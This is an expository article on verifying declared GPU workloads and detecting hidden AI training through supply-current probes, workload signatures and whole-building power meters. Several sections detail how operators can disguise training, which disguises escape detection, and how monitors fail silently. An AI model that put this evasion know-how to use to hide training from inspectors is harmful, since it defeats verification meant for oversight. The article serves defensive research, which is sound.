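Their software reduces each recording to 30 numbers, none of which depends on the absolute size of the current. Twenty-two describe how the signal divides between slow and fast variations, and the other eight describe how its strength changes over time, such as how regularly it repeats and how much of the recording is quiet. One random forest uses these numbers to separate AI work from everything else, and another separates training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari recommended the same arrangement for telemetry.

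To test the classifier on unfamiliar models, Gargiulo and Kulp repeatedly fitted it to some model families and scored it on the rest. It labelled 97 per cent of recordings correctly. Accuracy can be misleading when one class is much larger than the others: a classifier that always answered "training" would be right 55 per cent of the time on this collection. They therefore also calculated the macro-F1 score, which starts from two figures for each class. Precision is the share of recordings with a given label that really belong to the class. Recall is the detection rate for that class. The F1 score combines them:

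F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the three classes' F1 scores, so inference counts as much as training despite having a third as many recordings. The classifier scored 0.955 out of 1. A classifier that always answered "training" would score 0.24.

Telemetry classified workloads about as accurately as a current probe when nobody had disguised them. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right 97.6 per cent of the time on unfamiliar workloads, although it chose between only two labels. If the verifier can trust the operator, telemetry gives a similar answer and costs less than a probe.

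The non-AI workloads were also simpler than the programs people use. Apart from one idle baseline, they were short routines running in a loop, such as sorting, copying memory or multiplying matrices. None was a game or a complete scientific simulation. The inference recordings cover prefill but not decode, which makes the test harder in one way, because prefill is the phase most like training.

### Why the optimizer update stands out

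The forward and backward passes keep the arithmetic units busy, and the signal's strength stays fairly level. During the update, the arithmetic units mostly wait for memory, so the signal weakens and its remaining variations are mostly slow. This brief dip distinguishes training even from a continuous stream of prefill.

An operator can make the updates smaller or less frequent but can't train without them.

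### Training in disguise

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four kinds of disguise on all 17 models. They then "hardened" the classifier by adding disguised recordings to the examples it learned from. Like Rahman and Tajdari, they left out one kind of disguise at a time and tested the classifier on it.

| General kind of disguise | Detection by a classifier fitted only to honest work | Detection after learning from the other three kinds | Training speed lost |
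|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the pattern of the update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the work down | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Training a small add-on amid inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

The detection figures are 95 per cent confidence intervals for the average across the 17 models. The speed figures compare disguised training with open fine-tuning of the whole model, and come from four of the models.

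An interval of 48 to 88 per cent is very wide for an average of 17 models, which suggests that the classifier detected nearly every recording of some models and almost none of others. An operator who knew which models escaped detection could evade the classifier much more often than average.

The add-on disguise slowed training most on the smallest model, cutting its speed by 69 per cent. At that rate, ten days of undisguised training would take almost 33 days. On the largest model, the disguise cut speed by only 34 per cent, and the same work would take about 15 days. The operator also loses flexibility, because a small add-on can't change a model as freely as full training can. The disguise therefore suits adapting an existing model better than building a new one.

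Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected a similar disguise only 43 per cent of the time, and Gargiulo and Kulp think the probe's speed makes such disguises substantially harder to achieve. But the comparison probably overstates the probe's advantage, because Rahman and Tajdari designed their disguise by studying their own classifier.

### A rule aimed at the update

The forests struggled with the add-on disguise because most of their 30 numbers summarise the whole recording. The update filled only about 1 per cent of it, or 50 milliseconds, so it barely affected the result. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for a single dip:

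dip depth = 1 − (strength of the quietest 20 milliseconds ÷ median strength)

A perfectly level signal has a depth of 0. The disguised recordings had a median depth of about 0.68, so the signal fell to roughly a third of its usual strength. The rule changes a recording's label from inference to training if the dip is deeper than a threshold and more than half of the signal's power at that point comes from variations slower than 10,000 cycles per second. The frequency condition rules out moments when the chip is idle, because an idle chip's signal consists mainly of faster noise.

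With this rule, the hardened classifier detected the add-on disguise in 98 to 100 per cent of cases, even though it had been trained only on the other three kinds of disguise. The classifier trained only on honest work detected it in 90 to 100 per cent.

Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold using only honest recordings, choosing the lowest value at which the rule added no false alarms. This guarantees a perfect score on those recordings, so the score does not measure how the rule performs on new work. In the appendix, they therefore set the threshold on some of the honest recordings and counted false alarms on the rest. The rule raised the false-positive rate by 2.5 percentage points for the hardened classifier in the test with an unfamiliar disguise, and by 0.6 points for the classifier fitted only to honest work.

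A monitor that checks a chip every five seconds makes 720 checks an hour, so a rise of 2.5 percentage points in the false-alarm rate would mean 18 extra false alarms per chip every hour. The monitor could avoid this by waiting for several suspicious windows before raising an alarm, but that would weaken the rule, because it is meant to catch an isolated event.

The test behind the 98 per cent was also less demanding than it looks, because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule to catch this particular disguise, though they didn't use its recordings to set the threshold. They applied the rule only to this disguise, and an operator who knew about the rule might use a different disguise.

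### Other chips and longer training steps

All the recordings came from one H200. Gargiulo and Kulp are somewhat encouraged that telemetry worked across nine GPU models, but they haven't shown that a classifier for supply current transfers in the same way. One warning sign is that a hardened classifier built by their method labelled every prefill window in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* as training.

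The models were also small enough to train on a single chip. Exchanging gradients between chips might make training easier to recognise, as it did with telemetry, but a study of one chip can't test this.

A more practical limitation is that Gargiulo and Kulp adjusted the number and size of the groups of examples so that every training recording contained at least one complete update. Real training steps can take longer than the 5-second recording window. For example, by the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a billion-parameter model on 500,000 tokens per update takes about 6 seconds per step on an H200 at half its top speed. On a home computer with a third to a tenth of that capacity, each step would take 18 to 60 seconds, and most 5-second windows would contain no update. The monitor would have to recognise training from the forward and backward passes alone or record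 continuously until an update occurred.

### Fitting a probe to a home computer

A verifier would first have to measure all the current a graphics card draws. The card can draw up to 75 watts through its motherboard slot and the rest through one or more power cables, so a probe on the cables misses the current from the slot. A low-power card may have no power cable, and a laptop's GPU has none that a verifier could easily clamp a probe around. Van der Vlugt and colleagues measured the slot current by placing a modified adapter between the card and the motherboard. This works in a laboratory, but doing it in someone's home would mean taking the computer apart.

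The equipment is becoming affordable. The Debug Store's *Micsig RCP Series Rogowski AC Current Probe (RCP-XS)* gives a price of £805 before tax for a probe from the series that Gargiulo and Kulp used. Rahman's budget on Manifund allows $150 for a coil and $200 for a converter to digitise the sensor signals. The open design by van der Vlugt and colleagues costs less than €100 in parts, takes 20,000 readings a second and measures steady power as well as changes.

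That design may be too slow for the rule that catches the add-on disguise. A sensor can only record variations up to half its sampling rate, so this one would record nothing faster than 10,000 cycles per second, and every dip would meet the rule's frequency condition. If someone ran a chatbot at home, the pauses between answers could look like optimizer updates.

Nvidia shipped more than 5 million desktop GPUs in one quarter of 2023, according to Yang and colleagues, so adding €100 of sensor parts to each would have cost half a billion euros before installation. Manufacturers could instead use the current-sensing resistors that many cards already have. But the card's own software handles those readings, and some enthusiasts already tamper with the resistors to get around power limits.

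A sensor outside the case would be much easier to install. In *MagTracer*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) attached a $3 magnetic sensor to the outside of computers to detect malware that secretly mines cryptocurrency. Across 14 GPU models, including gaming cards, it detected more than 98 per cent of mining on average, with a false-positive rate below 0.7 per cent. The legitimate workloads in their tests included games, unlike those in Gargiulo and Kulp's.

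Training would be harder to detect than mining. Mining produced a distinct peak in the signal, at about 1,500 cycles per second on one card, and Xiao and colleagues could estimate the peak's frequency on other cards from those cards' specifications. But the peak disappeared into the noise when a graphics program ran at the same time, and they had to combine several measurements to detect mining reliably. Training has no such fixed frequency, and a verifier would have to check how the weight update appears in the signal on dozens of kinds of card.

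When the sensor is used to detect malware, the owner wants it to work and the attacker is too far away to touch it. An owner hiding training would also want to defeat the sensor, and could do so by moving it or using another computer. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that even a data centre would probably need continuous on-site monitoring, which is out of the question for private homes.

The signal can also reveal more than whether someone is training. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, 2021) describes recovering a network's structure from the magnetic field of the power cable, using only a $3 sensor and a single input. A household that accepted a probe would have to trust whoever received the signal to discard everything except the answer about training. Volunteers might accept this for a study of how home computers behave, and their recordings of games would fill the largest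 gap in the evidence. Using the probe to enforce a ban against people who don't want to be monitored is realistic only where inspectors can guard the machine.

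## Comparing a chip's activity with declared work

Inspectors who can guard a machine can also require its operator to state in advance what it will run. The monitor can then compare the chip's activity with recordings of the permitted work and raise an alarm when they don't match, without having to recognise training.

### From a witnessed recording to an alarm

Scher and Thiergart set out this method in 2024, because they expected a determined state to be able to fool an ordinary classifier. They call the recordings signatures, and the procedure has four steps:

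1. The operator runs its most common permitted workloads while an inspector with temporary access to the code confirms what is running.
2. The inspector records measures such as power draw and network traffic, and fits a statistical model to them.
3. The inspector gives up access to the code. From then on, the monitor checks only that the readings stay close enough to the recordings.
4. If the readings depart from the recordings, or the operator introduces a new type of workload, the inspector looks at the code again.

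An ordinary classifier is trained on the verifier's own chips and programs, which may differ from the operator's. It could also be easy to fool. Scher and Thiergart give the example of training that uses 40 per cent of a chip's capacity and inference that uses 20 per cent. An operator could slow the training until it also used 20 per cent. The training would then take twice as long, which a government might accept. Slowing the training alone wouldn't fool the signature method, because the training would also have to reproduce the pattern of one particular model running on that hardware.

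The drawback is that inspectors see some of the operator's code, which may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. They don't need to see how the operator uses it, because a model answering questions about sport should load a chip in much the same way as it would when answering questions about cybersecurity. The operator could therefore use harmless questions for the recording. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might live on site with restricted contact with their home country. If AI keeps developing quickly, what the inspectors learned could be out of date within months or a couple of years.

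Scher and Thiergart had no measurements of their own, and they left several practical questions open. Nobody knew whether a signature would stay the same from week to week, or how often inspectors would have to investigate an alarm. It was also unclear how finely to define a workload. The same language model might have one signature on 16 chips and another on 128, in which case the inspectors would have to record both.

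### A test on one H200

Tom Kimpson, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, tested the method in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published in November 2026. The experiment used one H200 and the same kind of current probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used. Kimpson made 62 recordings, totalling 23.4 hours. They were much longer than Gargiulo and Kulp's so that hidden training could start and stop in the middle of permitted work, as it might in a real data centre.

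The declared work consisted of decode, prefill and idling. All the AI workloads used a small language model with 168 million parameters. Kimpson reduced each 5-second window to 25 numbers adapted from those Gargiulo and Kulp used. Kimpson then fitted a model of normal activity to about an hour of declared work.

The model is an isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data. Each of its 500 trees takes a random sample of windows and keeps dividing them at random, for instance into those with more and less slow variation, until every window is on its own. An unusual window has few neighbours, so it takes few divisions to isolate. The forest turns the average number of divisions into a score:

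score = 2^(−divisions needed ÷ divisions expected on average)

A window scores 0.5 if isolating it takes the expected number of divisions, which is about 10 with the software's usual settings. The score rises towards 1 as a window takes fewer divisions to isolate.

Kimpson then set the threshold for flagging a window using recordings of decode and idling made on another day. The threshold was 0.629, or about seven divisions, and only a small, fixed share of the windows in those recordings scored higher. A new window started every second, and the monitor raised an alarm only if it flagged three out of five consecutive windows, so one odd window could not trigger it.

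The disguised training fell into five groups. Some of it alternated with inference or ran alongside it, and some had an altered rhythm or power draw. The check was fitted to recordings that contained no training, yet it flagged every window of training that ran alongside inference and at least 99.9 per cent of windows in each of the other groups.

Kimpson tested it as a continuous monitor on 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference for between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. It detected all of them. In 47 episodes, an alarm was already active at the start, perhaps left over from the previous episode. The median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds. The monitor also detected every episode under stricter and looser thresholds and alarm rules.

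The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. During those 28 minutes the chip was running decode and the monitor raised no alarms. A test that short is compatible with a true rate of up to about six false alarms an hour. The test day included no prefill.

The disguises were also easier than some in earlier studies. Kimpson didn't adjust them to defeat the monitor, and didn't include the add-on disguise that was hardest for Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier. The 99.9 per cent therefore can't be compared with the 43 per cent that Rahman and Tajdari reported for their hardest disguise. The results show that a verifier can detect several kinds of hidden training without having seen any of them. It is unknown how well the check would work against an operator who had studied it.

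Kimpson also fitted a classifier to labelled examples of training from the same chip. It did nearly as well, flagging all the training that ran alongside inference and at least 76 per cent of windows in every other disguised run. But it raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of decode. A verifier could rarely fit such a classifier, because doing so would mean running prohibited work on the operator's own hardware.

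### Loud and silent failures

The reference consists of the recordings that define normal activity and those that set the threshold, and the check depends on both. Kimpson changed the reference to see what would happen if inspectors left something out.

| Work used to define normal activity | Work used to set the threshold | Effect on hidden training | Effect on declared work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
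| Decode, prefill and idling | Decode and idling | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours | Works |
| Decode only | Decode only | All training alongside inference flagged | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud failure |
| Decode only | Decode and idling | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Silent failure |

In the second row, the inspectors forgot to record an idle chip, so the monitor treated idling as a violation. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless, but the verifier can tell that something is wrong and make the missing recording. A count of alarms would have hidden even this failure, because there were only four in more than eight hours of idling, although together they lasted almost the whole time.

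The third row shows a more dangerous case, in which the inspectors used idling to set the threshold but not to define normal activity. Because the model of normal activity covered only decode, idling scored high and raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. The monitor correctly raised no alarm on decode or idling, but it also missed every episode of hidden training, which scored below the new threshold. Nobody had cheated, and the verifier could not have told from the monitor's output that it had stopped working.

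An operator could deliberately cause the same kind of failure by training while the inspectors build the reference. The monitor's model may then classify training as normal, or the threshold may rise too high for training to set off an alarm. Kimpson simulated both, and in each case the monitor began to miss hidden training without raising more alarms on declared work.

### Why inspectors must witness the reference

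The inspectors therefore have to make sure that no training happens during the recording. This takes more than watching an engineer start a program. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may struggle to be confident that the chip is running the code they are shown. Kimpson suggests that a classifier built elsewhere might screen the recordings for training, but the candidate, Gargiulo and Kulp's hardened classifier, would also reject genuine recordings of prefill.

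Arms inspectors face a similar problem when they check nuclear warheads against a reference. Research & Development World, a trade magazine, describes a detector that can confirm that two objects are identical without recording anything secret about either. To prove that the objects are warheads, the two countries must first agree on one authentic "golden" warhead. Every object that matches it is then authentic too, but if the countries are wrong about the original, they will also be wrong about the objects that match it.

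Unlike a warhead, an AI company's workload changes as the company introduces new models and runs old ones differently, and each change may alter the signature. Scher and Thiergart's procedure requires another witnessed recording for every new type of workload with its own signature. The verifier could instead record permitted work on its own chips, where the operator can't interfere. But those recordings would have to match the operator's chips closely enough, which is the problem the signature method was meant to avoid.

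Witnessing can't rule out honest mistakes like the one in the third row of the table, so the verifier also has to run known training on the chip and check that the finished monitor flags it (a positive control). This test would have caught that mistake, because the monitor in the third row flagged only 0.17 per cent of undisguised training, while the working one flagged all of it.

One control run isn't always enough, because a monitor can flag some training and miss other training. In one of Kimpson's simulations, the monitor missed training that ran alongside inference but flagged nearly all undisguised training. In another, it missed full fine-tuning but flagged every window of training for a small add-on. Useful controls have to resemble the hidden training the verifier is worried about, so they should include several kinds of training and some disguises.

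This removes part of the method's main advantage. The verifier can build the monitor without examples of hidden training, but needs them to check that it works. The verifier therefore has to guess which disguises an operator might use, as it would when building a classifier. A wrong guess does less harm here because the monitor may still detect a disguise that nobody tested.

### Different days and thin margins

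A signature can change even when the work doesn't. Kimpson fitted a small reference to 10 windows from about four minutes of decode, and repeated this for runs on three different days. On average, these references flagged 29 per cent of decode from the other days. They also flagged 11 per cent of the rest of their own run, so some of the errors came from using too few windows. The others apparently came from differences between the days and in how the recordings were made.

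The full reference, which drew on several sessions, was much steadier. Across five decode recordings from four days, it flagged only 5 of 850 windows, the first in each recording. Three of those recordings were part of the reference, which made the test easier, but it flagged only 0.6 per cent of windows in the other two. Inspectors will therefore probably need more than one visit to get a usable signature.

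Even with the full reference, hidden training came close to passing as declared work. In the hardest case, the lowest-scoring window of training scored 0.658, against the threshold of 0.629. The threshold is uncertain because it rests on only two recordings. Kimpson resampled them and estimated that the threshold could have been as high as 0.641, which would leave a margin of 0.017, or less than half a division in the forest's trees. An operator serving dozens of models to a changing number of users would have far more varied declared work than one small model on one chip, and Kimpson didn't test how much of the margin would remain in that case.

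Classifiers fitted elsewhere had a worse problem with the same recordings. Kimpson rebuilt two classifiers from data that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The one fitted only to honest work flagged 2.4 per cent of declared prefill but missed the hardest hidden run. The other, also fitted to disguised training, caught that run but flagged all of the declared prefill. A verifier choosing between them could not have known in advance which mistake to expect.

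The rebuilt classifiers may have been at some disadvantage. Kimpson's equipment took fewer readings and filtered them differently. With this set-up, the method was 91 per cent accurate on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, compared with the 97 per cent they had reported. But a real verifier's equipment would also differ from that used in the original study.

### An alarm means "undeclared"

The check measures how far a chip's activity departs from the declaration, and many things besides training can cause a departure. In Kimpson's test, hidden training, open training and ordinary non-AI calculations all scored between 0.66 and 0.71. A higher score was not stronger evidence of training. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI work for almost an hour, the monitor signalled an alarm 99.8 per cent of the time, while the classifier fitted to the same chip raised no alarm.

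Under an agreement that requires operators to declare everything, the monitor's alarm was justified. Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which inspectors must investigate but which doesn't establish a violation. The operator may have installed an update or forgotten to declare a maintenance job. Inspectors would need a way to determine the cause, such as rereading the code.

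Records of the data centre's traffic could also help check declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a separate, secure cluster would repeat the work and compare the results with the recorded outgoing traffic.

The method also avoids some arguments about what counts as training. The monitor flagged a run that discarded all its updates, just as it flagged other training. The verifier didn't have to decide whether this run was training, because nobody had declared it and the operator would have to explain it in any case.

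### Open-ended use at home

The declared-work method suits a chip that runs a few predictable jobs. A personal computer tends to run many jobs that are hard to predict, because its owner can install a new program at any time without permission.

Network security researchers ran into this difficulty long ago. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few organisations used machine learning to detect intruders on their networks, although academics had studied the idea for years. Much of that research involved training a system on normal traffic and flagging everything else as suspicious. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is much better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding things that don't. A spam filter is trained on many examples of spam, but an anomaly detector is trained only on normal activity, so it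 needs a nearly complete picture of what is normal. That is hard to get because traffic on even a single network varies enormously from hour to hour.

They also pointed out that an anomaly is only something new, whereas a network administrator wants to know whether it is harmful. Finding out takes time, so a detector that often flags new but harmless activity soon stops being worth using.

The title refers to the "closed world" assumption that anything missing from a list of permitted examples must be forbidden. The assumption fails for computer networks because people constantly use them in new, legitimate ways. Kimpson cites Sommer and Paxson and replies that an agreement can make the assumption true by rule. If operators must declare every workload, anything undeclared is a breach, or at least something they have to explain.

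That reply is convincing for a data centre that serves a handful of models. It is weaker for a cloud company whose customers run their own programs, and it fails for homes. A household would have to register each game, video editor and school project before using it, and someone would have to record a signature for each one on each model of graphics card. If the owner forgot to register a program, the monitor would probably keep sounding the alarm for as long as the program ran, as it did during Kimpson's undeclared calculations.

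People might need to declare only a few broad classes of use, such as games, video, office work and running a chatbot. Scher and Thiergart similarly expect a large share of AI chips in data centres to run a small number of popular models. Some evidence also suggests that a signature can cover more than one program. Kimpson's single model of normal activity classified decode, prefill and idling all as normal. In *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a verifier that had learned only from Llama models recognised the training of Qwen models as similar.

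But a class has to be broad enough to include everything its name describes and narrow enough to exclude training. Kimpson's results suggest this would be hard. A reference without prefill flagged all prefill activity, even though prefill and decode are two phases of running the same model. Games differ from one another far more than those phases do, so a reference that covered all games would accept a much wider range of activity. Hidden training would only need to fall somewhere in that range, and the margin was thin even with three kinds of declared work.

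If an inspector recorded a game with a lighting network as permitted work, the reference would include real training, even if the owner were fully honest. The lighting network is tiny and its activity is mixed with graphics, so this might do no harm. It might also make the monitor less sensitive to other training, with no sign that anything was wrong. The verifier would have to run positive controls on each kind of card to find out.

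Broad classes would also leave out unusual uses, which matter more at home than in a data centre. A student simulating airflow or an artist trying a new rendering program would set off the alarm because few other people do the same thing.

Scher and Thiergart would exclude most GPUs that aren't intended for data centres, but the method could work on a personal device with a narrow job, such as a desktop computer that a company uses only to run one language model. Games consoles also have a fixed list of permitted programs, but the manufacturer can check each program's digital signature before it starts, which is simpler and more reliable than comparing power draw with a recording.

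## Reading the power of a whole building

The monitors described so far need readings from each machine, and a large data centre has thousands. A meter on the building's incoming supply could cover them all, but it would record less detail than a probe on one cable.

In October 2026, Kimpson, Mauricio Baker of the University of Oxford, and Emlyn Graham published two studies of what such a meter can establish. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tries to detect training by the rhythm of its power draw. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculates how much undeclared computation an operator could hide within a given energy total.

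### A pulse that grid operators already notice

Training chips pause together between steps, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) puts these swings at tens of megawatts, repeating every 1 to 20 seconds.

The swings are big enough to worry grid operators. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, issued an alert in May 2026 after observing significant oscillations from large computing loads. The oscillations happened within seconds and left operators little or no time to react, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

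Ordinary electricity meters are too slow to record the pulse. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) explains that training looks like a large, fairly steady industrial load when measured hourly. Smart meters at British data centres record every half hour, according to Computer Weekly. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports that even the power-management software in Meta's 150-megawatt cluster reads the electrical equipment at most once a second. A verifier would therefore have to install a faster meter.

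### Following a wandering frequency

Companies keep detailed power readings from their training facilities private, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested their detector on simulated readings. They took their model of training from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. In each simulated run, the power pattern repeats between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second, and power drops by about 30 per cent during each pause.

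They added a slow drift in the frequency, because a real run slows down whenever one chip overheats or a network link becomes congested. They also had to build their own model of inference, in which power fluctuates strongly but irregularly, and they haven't checked it against real servers.

A simple detector would break the power trace down into frequencies and look for one that stands out. In the simulations, this caught 98 per cent of training runs with a steady frequency, but only 59 per cent when the frequency typically wandered by 0.1 cycles per second, and 23 per cent when it wandered by 0.4. As the frequency wanders, the signal spreads across neighbouring frequencies until none stands out.

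The new detector follows the frequency instead:

1. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. It divides each strength by the median for that frame and takes the natural logarithm, which gives the contrast. A frequency three times as strong as the median has a contrast of 1.1.
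4. It picks one frequency in each frame, so that together they form the path with the best score.

score = (total contrast along the path − number of frequency steps) ÷ 36

A frequency step is a move from one of the 23 frequencies to the next. The penalty for each step lets the path follow a real drift but discourages jumps between unrelated peaks. During training, the strongest frequency in one frame is usually close to the strongest in the next, so the path can follow it with little penalty. During inference, the peaks are scattered, so the path must either include weaker ones or incur large penalties for long jumps.

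The detector searches the 23³⁶ possible paths without trying each one. For each frequency in each frame, it keeps only the best path that ends there, then extends those paths into the next frame. This is the Viterbi algorithm, which engineers had already used to track sounds in sonar and physicists had used to search for gravitational waves.

The detector reports training when the score exceeds a threshold, which was about 0.91 in one set of tests. One recording of simulated inference scored 0.73. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute recordings without a large training run, the tracker caught every run whose frequency drifted by up to 0.4 cycles per second, and 96 per cent of runs at the largest drift tested, 1.5 cycles per second. All the recordings included small training and fine-tuning jobs that used a tenth of the available power, so the tracker had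 to ignore their weaker pulses.

The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is uncertain because each test used only 200 recordings without a large training run, of which the threshold wrongly flagged two. The true rate could plausibly be two or three times higher. It would also differ in a real building whose inference didn't resemble the modelled inference. A verifier could set the threshold from the building's own power readings, but would first need some known to contain no training, which again raises the problem of witnessing the reference.

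### How fast the meter must be

The tracker worked well with two or more readings a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. Each reading also had to average power over no more than half a second. If a meter averages over a full second and the training cycle lasts one second, every reading covers one complete rise and fall, so the pulse disappears. Averaging over a second cut detection to 32 per cent even when the meter reported 20 times a second.

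Some training makes power draw rise and fall too slowly for the tracker to detect. The tracker searches for 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second, which means cycles lasting about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but Krajacic and colleagues' range extends to 20 seconds. A measured GPU trace in *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) also has a cycle of about 20 seconds. The verifier could search for slower cycles by using longer frames, but the published detection rates wouldn't apply to those cycles.

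### Irregular schedules and a day of evidence

An operator who knows how the tracker works can try to break up the rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in total, and the tracker still caught at least 95 per cent of recordings at 43 of them. The most effective was an irregular schedule. The table shows two versions, labelled A and B.

| | Schedule A | Schedule B |
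|---|---|---|
| Five-minute recordings missed | 55% | 73% |
| Extra computation needed | 267% | 93% |
| Runs caught within one hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |

Training takes more computation because the network learns less from each example and so needs more examples to reach the same quality. The chips work as fast as before, but a run that would normally take ten days would take about 37 days with schedule A and 19 with schedule B.

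An operator would choose schedule B, which needs less computation and is harder to detect. Retuning the training reduced the extra computation for schedule B to 81 per cent, so hiding would nearly double the computation rather than add the 267 per cent at the top of the range. These figures come from training a language model with only 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens. Nobody has measured the extra computation for a large model.

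The last three rows of the table are much better for the verifier than the first because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, a building without a large training run would produce about three false alarms a day, so a single alarm is weak evidence of such a run. The verifier needs a way to combine weak evidence from many recordings without accumulating false alarms.

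The method works like a series of fair bets. The verifier first compares each new recording with 5,000 simulated ones without a large training run:

p = (1 + number that scored at least as high) ÷ 5,001

It then multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by 1 ÷ (2√p), and raises the alarm if the total passes 1,000. An ordinary recording has a p of about 0.5, which multiplies the total by 0.71, so the total usually shrinks. A recording that outscores all 5,000 multiplies it by 35, so two in a row raise the alarm after ten minutes.

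The multiplier averages no more than 1 when there is no large training run. A gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching £1,000, and the chance of a false alarm has the same limit, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the method raised three false alarms.

That guarantee requires the recordings to be independent of one another. In a real building, a cooling pump with a steady rhythm could raise the score in one recording after another until the total passed 1,000.

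The 87 per cent figure is probably too optimistic against an operator who knows the detector. Whether a run escaped detection depended largely on its basic rhythm, which the simulation chose at random. Such an operator could instead choose a rhythm that was more likely to escape. Nearly all the runs that escaped detection on the first day would have done so indefinitely, because their running totals didn't grow on average.

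### Pulses without training, and training without pulses

The tracker detects a rhythm, and other work can have the same rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated five such loads:

- a training run that discards its updates
- a program that calculates gradients without updating anything
- a non-AI program that alternates between heavy and light work
- a power controller that switches regularly between two levels
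- a chatbot whose requests arrive in regular waves

Three classifiers that used more information than the tracker's score each flagged all five loads at least 97 per cent of the time. Under the backward-pass test, discarded updates and gradient calculations count as training, so alarms on those two loads would be correct and alarms on the other three would be false.

The simulation cannot show how often such false alarms would happen, because its loads were designed to look like training. But at least one of those loads has a real counterpart. On a single A100, the card's own power management produced a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second whenever the load varied, which is within the range the tracker searches.

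This false signal should fade in a large building. The controllers on separate cards don't run in step, so their combined swing grows only with the square root of the number of cards, while the swing from synchronised training grows in proportion to the number. With 10,000 cards, the swing from training would be 10,000 times what it is on one card, while the swing from the controllers would be only about 100 times what it is on one card. A verifier could also list each building's known rhythms and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their instruments. But an operator who saw the list could train at one of the listed frequencies.

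Training that nobody is trying to hide may also stop producing a pulse, because grid rules may soon give more operators a reason to smooth their power. In its *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026), California's grid operator, CAISO, mentions limits on slow, repeated power swings among the measures it is still evaluating.

If the operator smooths power with batteries, the verifier can put the meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, which must charge and discharge in time with the training. *EasyRider* describes a design with energy storage in each rack of servers, which would require a meter in every rack instead of one for the whole building. Moving the meter doesn't help if the operator smooths power with software, because the software evens out the power that the chips themselves draw.

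### One card in a home

A single graphics card lacks the shared pauses that make a data centre's power draw rise and fall. When Kimpson, Baker and Graham trained a model on one A100, the rhythm of training changed the card's power draw by only about 0.4 per cent, or about 1.5 watts out of roughly 370.

A household meter would have to distinguish that ripple from the load of other appliances, and a refrigerator switching on can change the load by a hundred watts. The card's power controller also interferes more here, because there are no other controllers to cancel out its rhythm. If a home computer had several cards, its power draw would probably pulse more strongly because the cards would have to wait for one another, but most home computers have only one.

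### How much hidden work fits into an energy total

Power meters might still be useful for checking how much computation was done. Baker and colleagues proposed using them to check whether an operator's declared computation adds up to the total expected from the data centre's power use. If the chips used more energy than the declared work could explain, they must also have done other work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* tests this idea under the generous assumptions that the meter is perfect and that the verifier already knows the declared work ran in the declared number format.

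A verifier with only a power meter can't tell whether a chip did a few operations that each used a lot of energy or many that each used little. On an A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format. With the format fixed at 16 bits, it still ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Most of that variation came from the numbers being multiplied, because a circuit uses energy when its bits flip between 0 and 1.

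The largest amount of hidden work depends on these quantities:

- *C* is the number of operations the chip could do in the period at full speed, in the declared format.
- *h* is the share of *C* that the declared work uses.
- *r*ₕᵢ and *r*ₗₒ are the highest and lowest energy that a declared operation could plausibly take.
- *r*꜀ is the lowest energy that a hidden operation could take.
- Δ*E* is the uncertainty in the chip's overhead, the energy it uses for everything except arithmetic.
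- γ is the chip's top speed for hidden operations divided by its top speed for declared ones.

The verifier has to accept any energy total that honest work could produce. The highest such total is *r*ₕᵢ*hC* plus the highest possible overhead. If the declared work really costs only *r*ₗₒ per operation and the overhead is at its lowest, the operator can spend the difference on hidden operations without exceeding that total. The spare energy is (*r*ₕᵢ − *r*ₗₒ)*hC* + Δ*E*. Dividing it by *r*꜀ gives the number of hidden operations it can pay for, and dividing again by *C* expresses this as a share of the chip's capacity:

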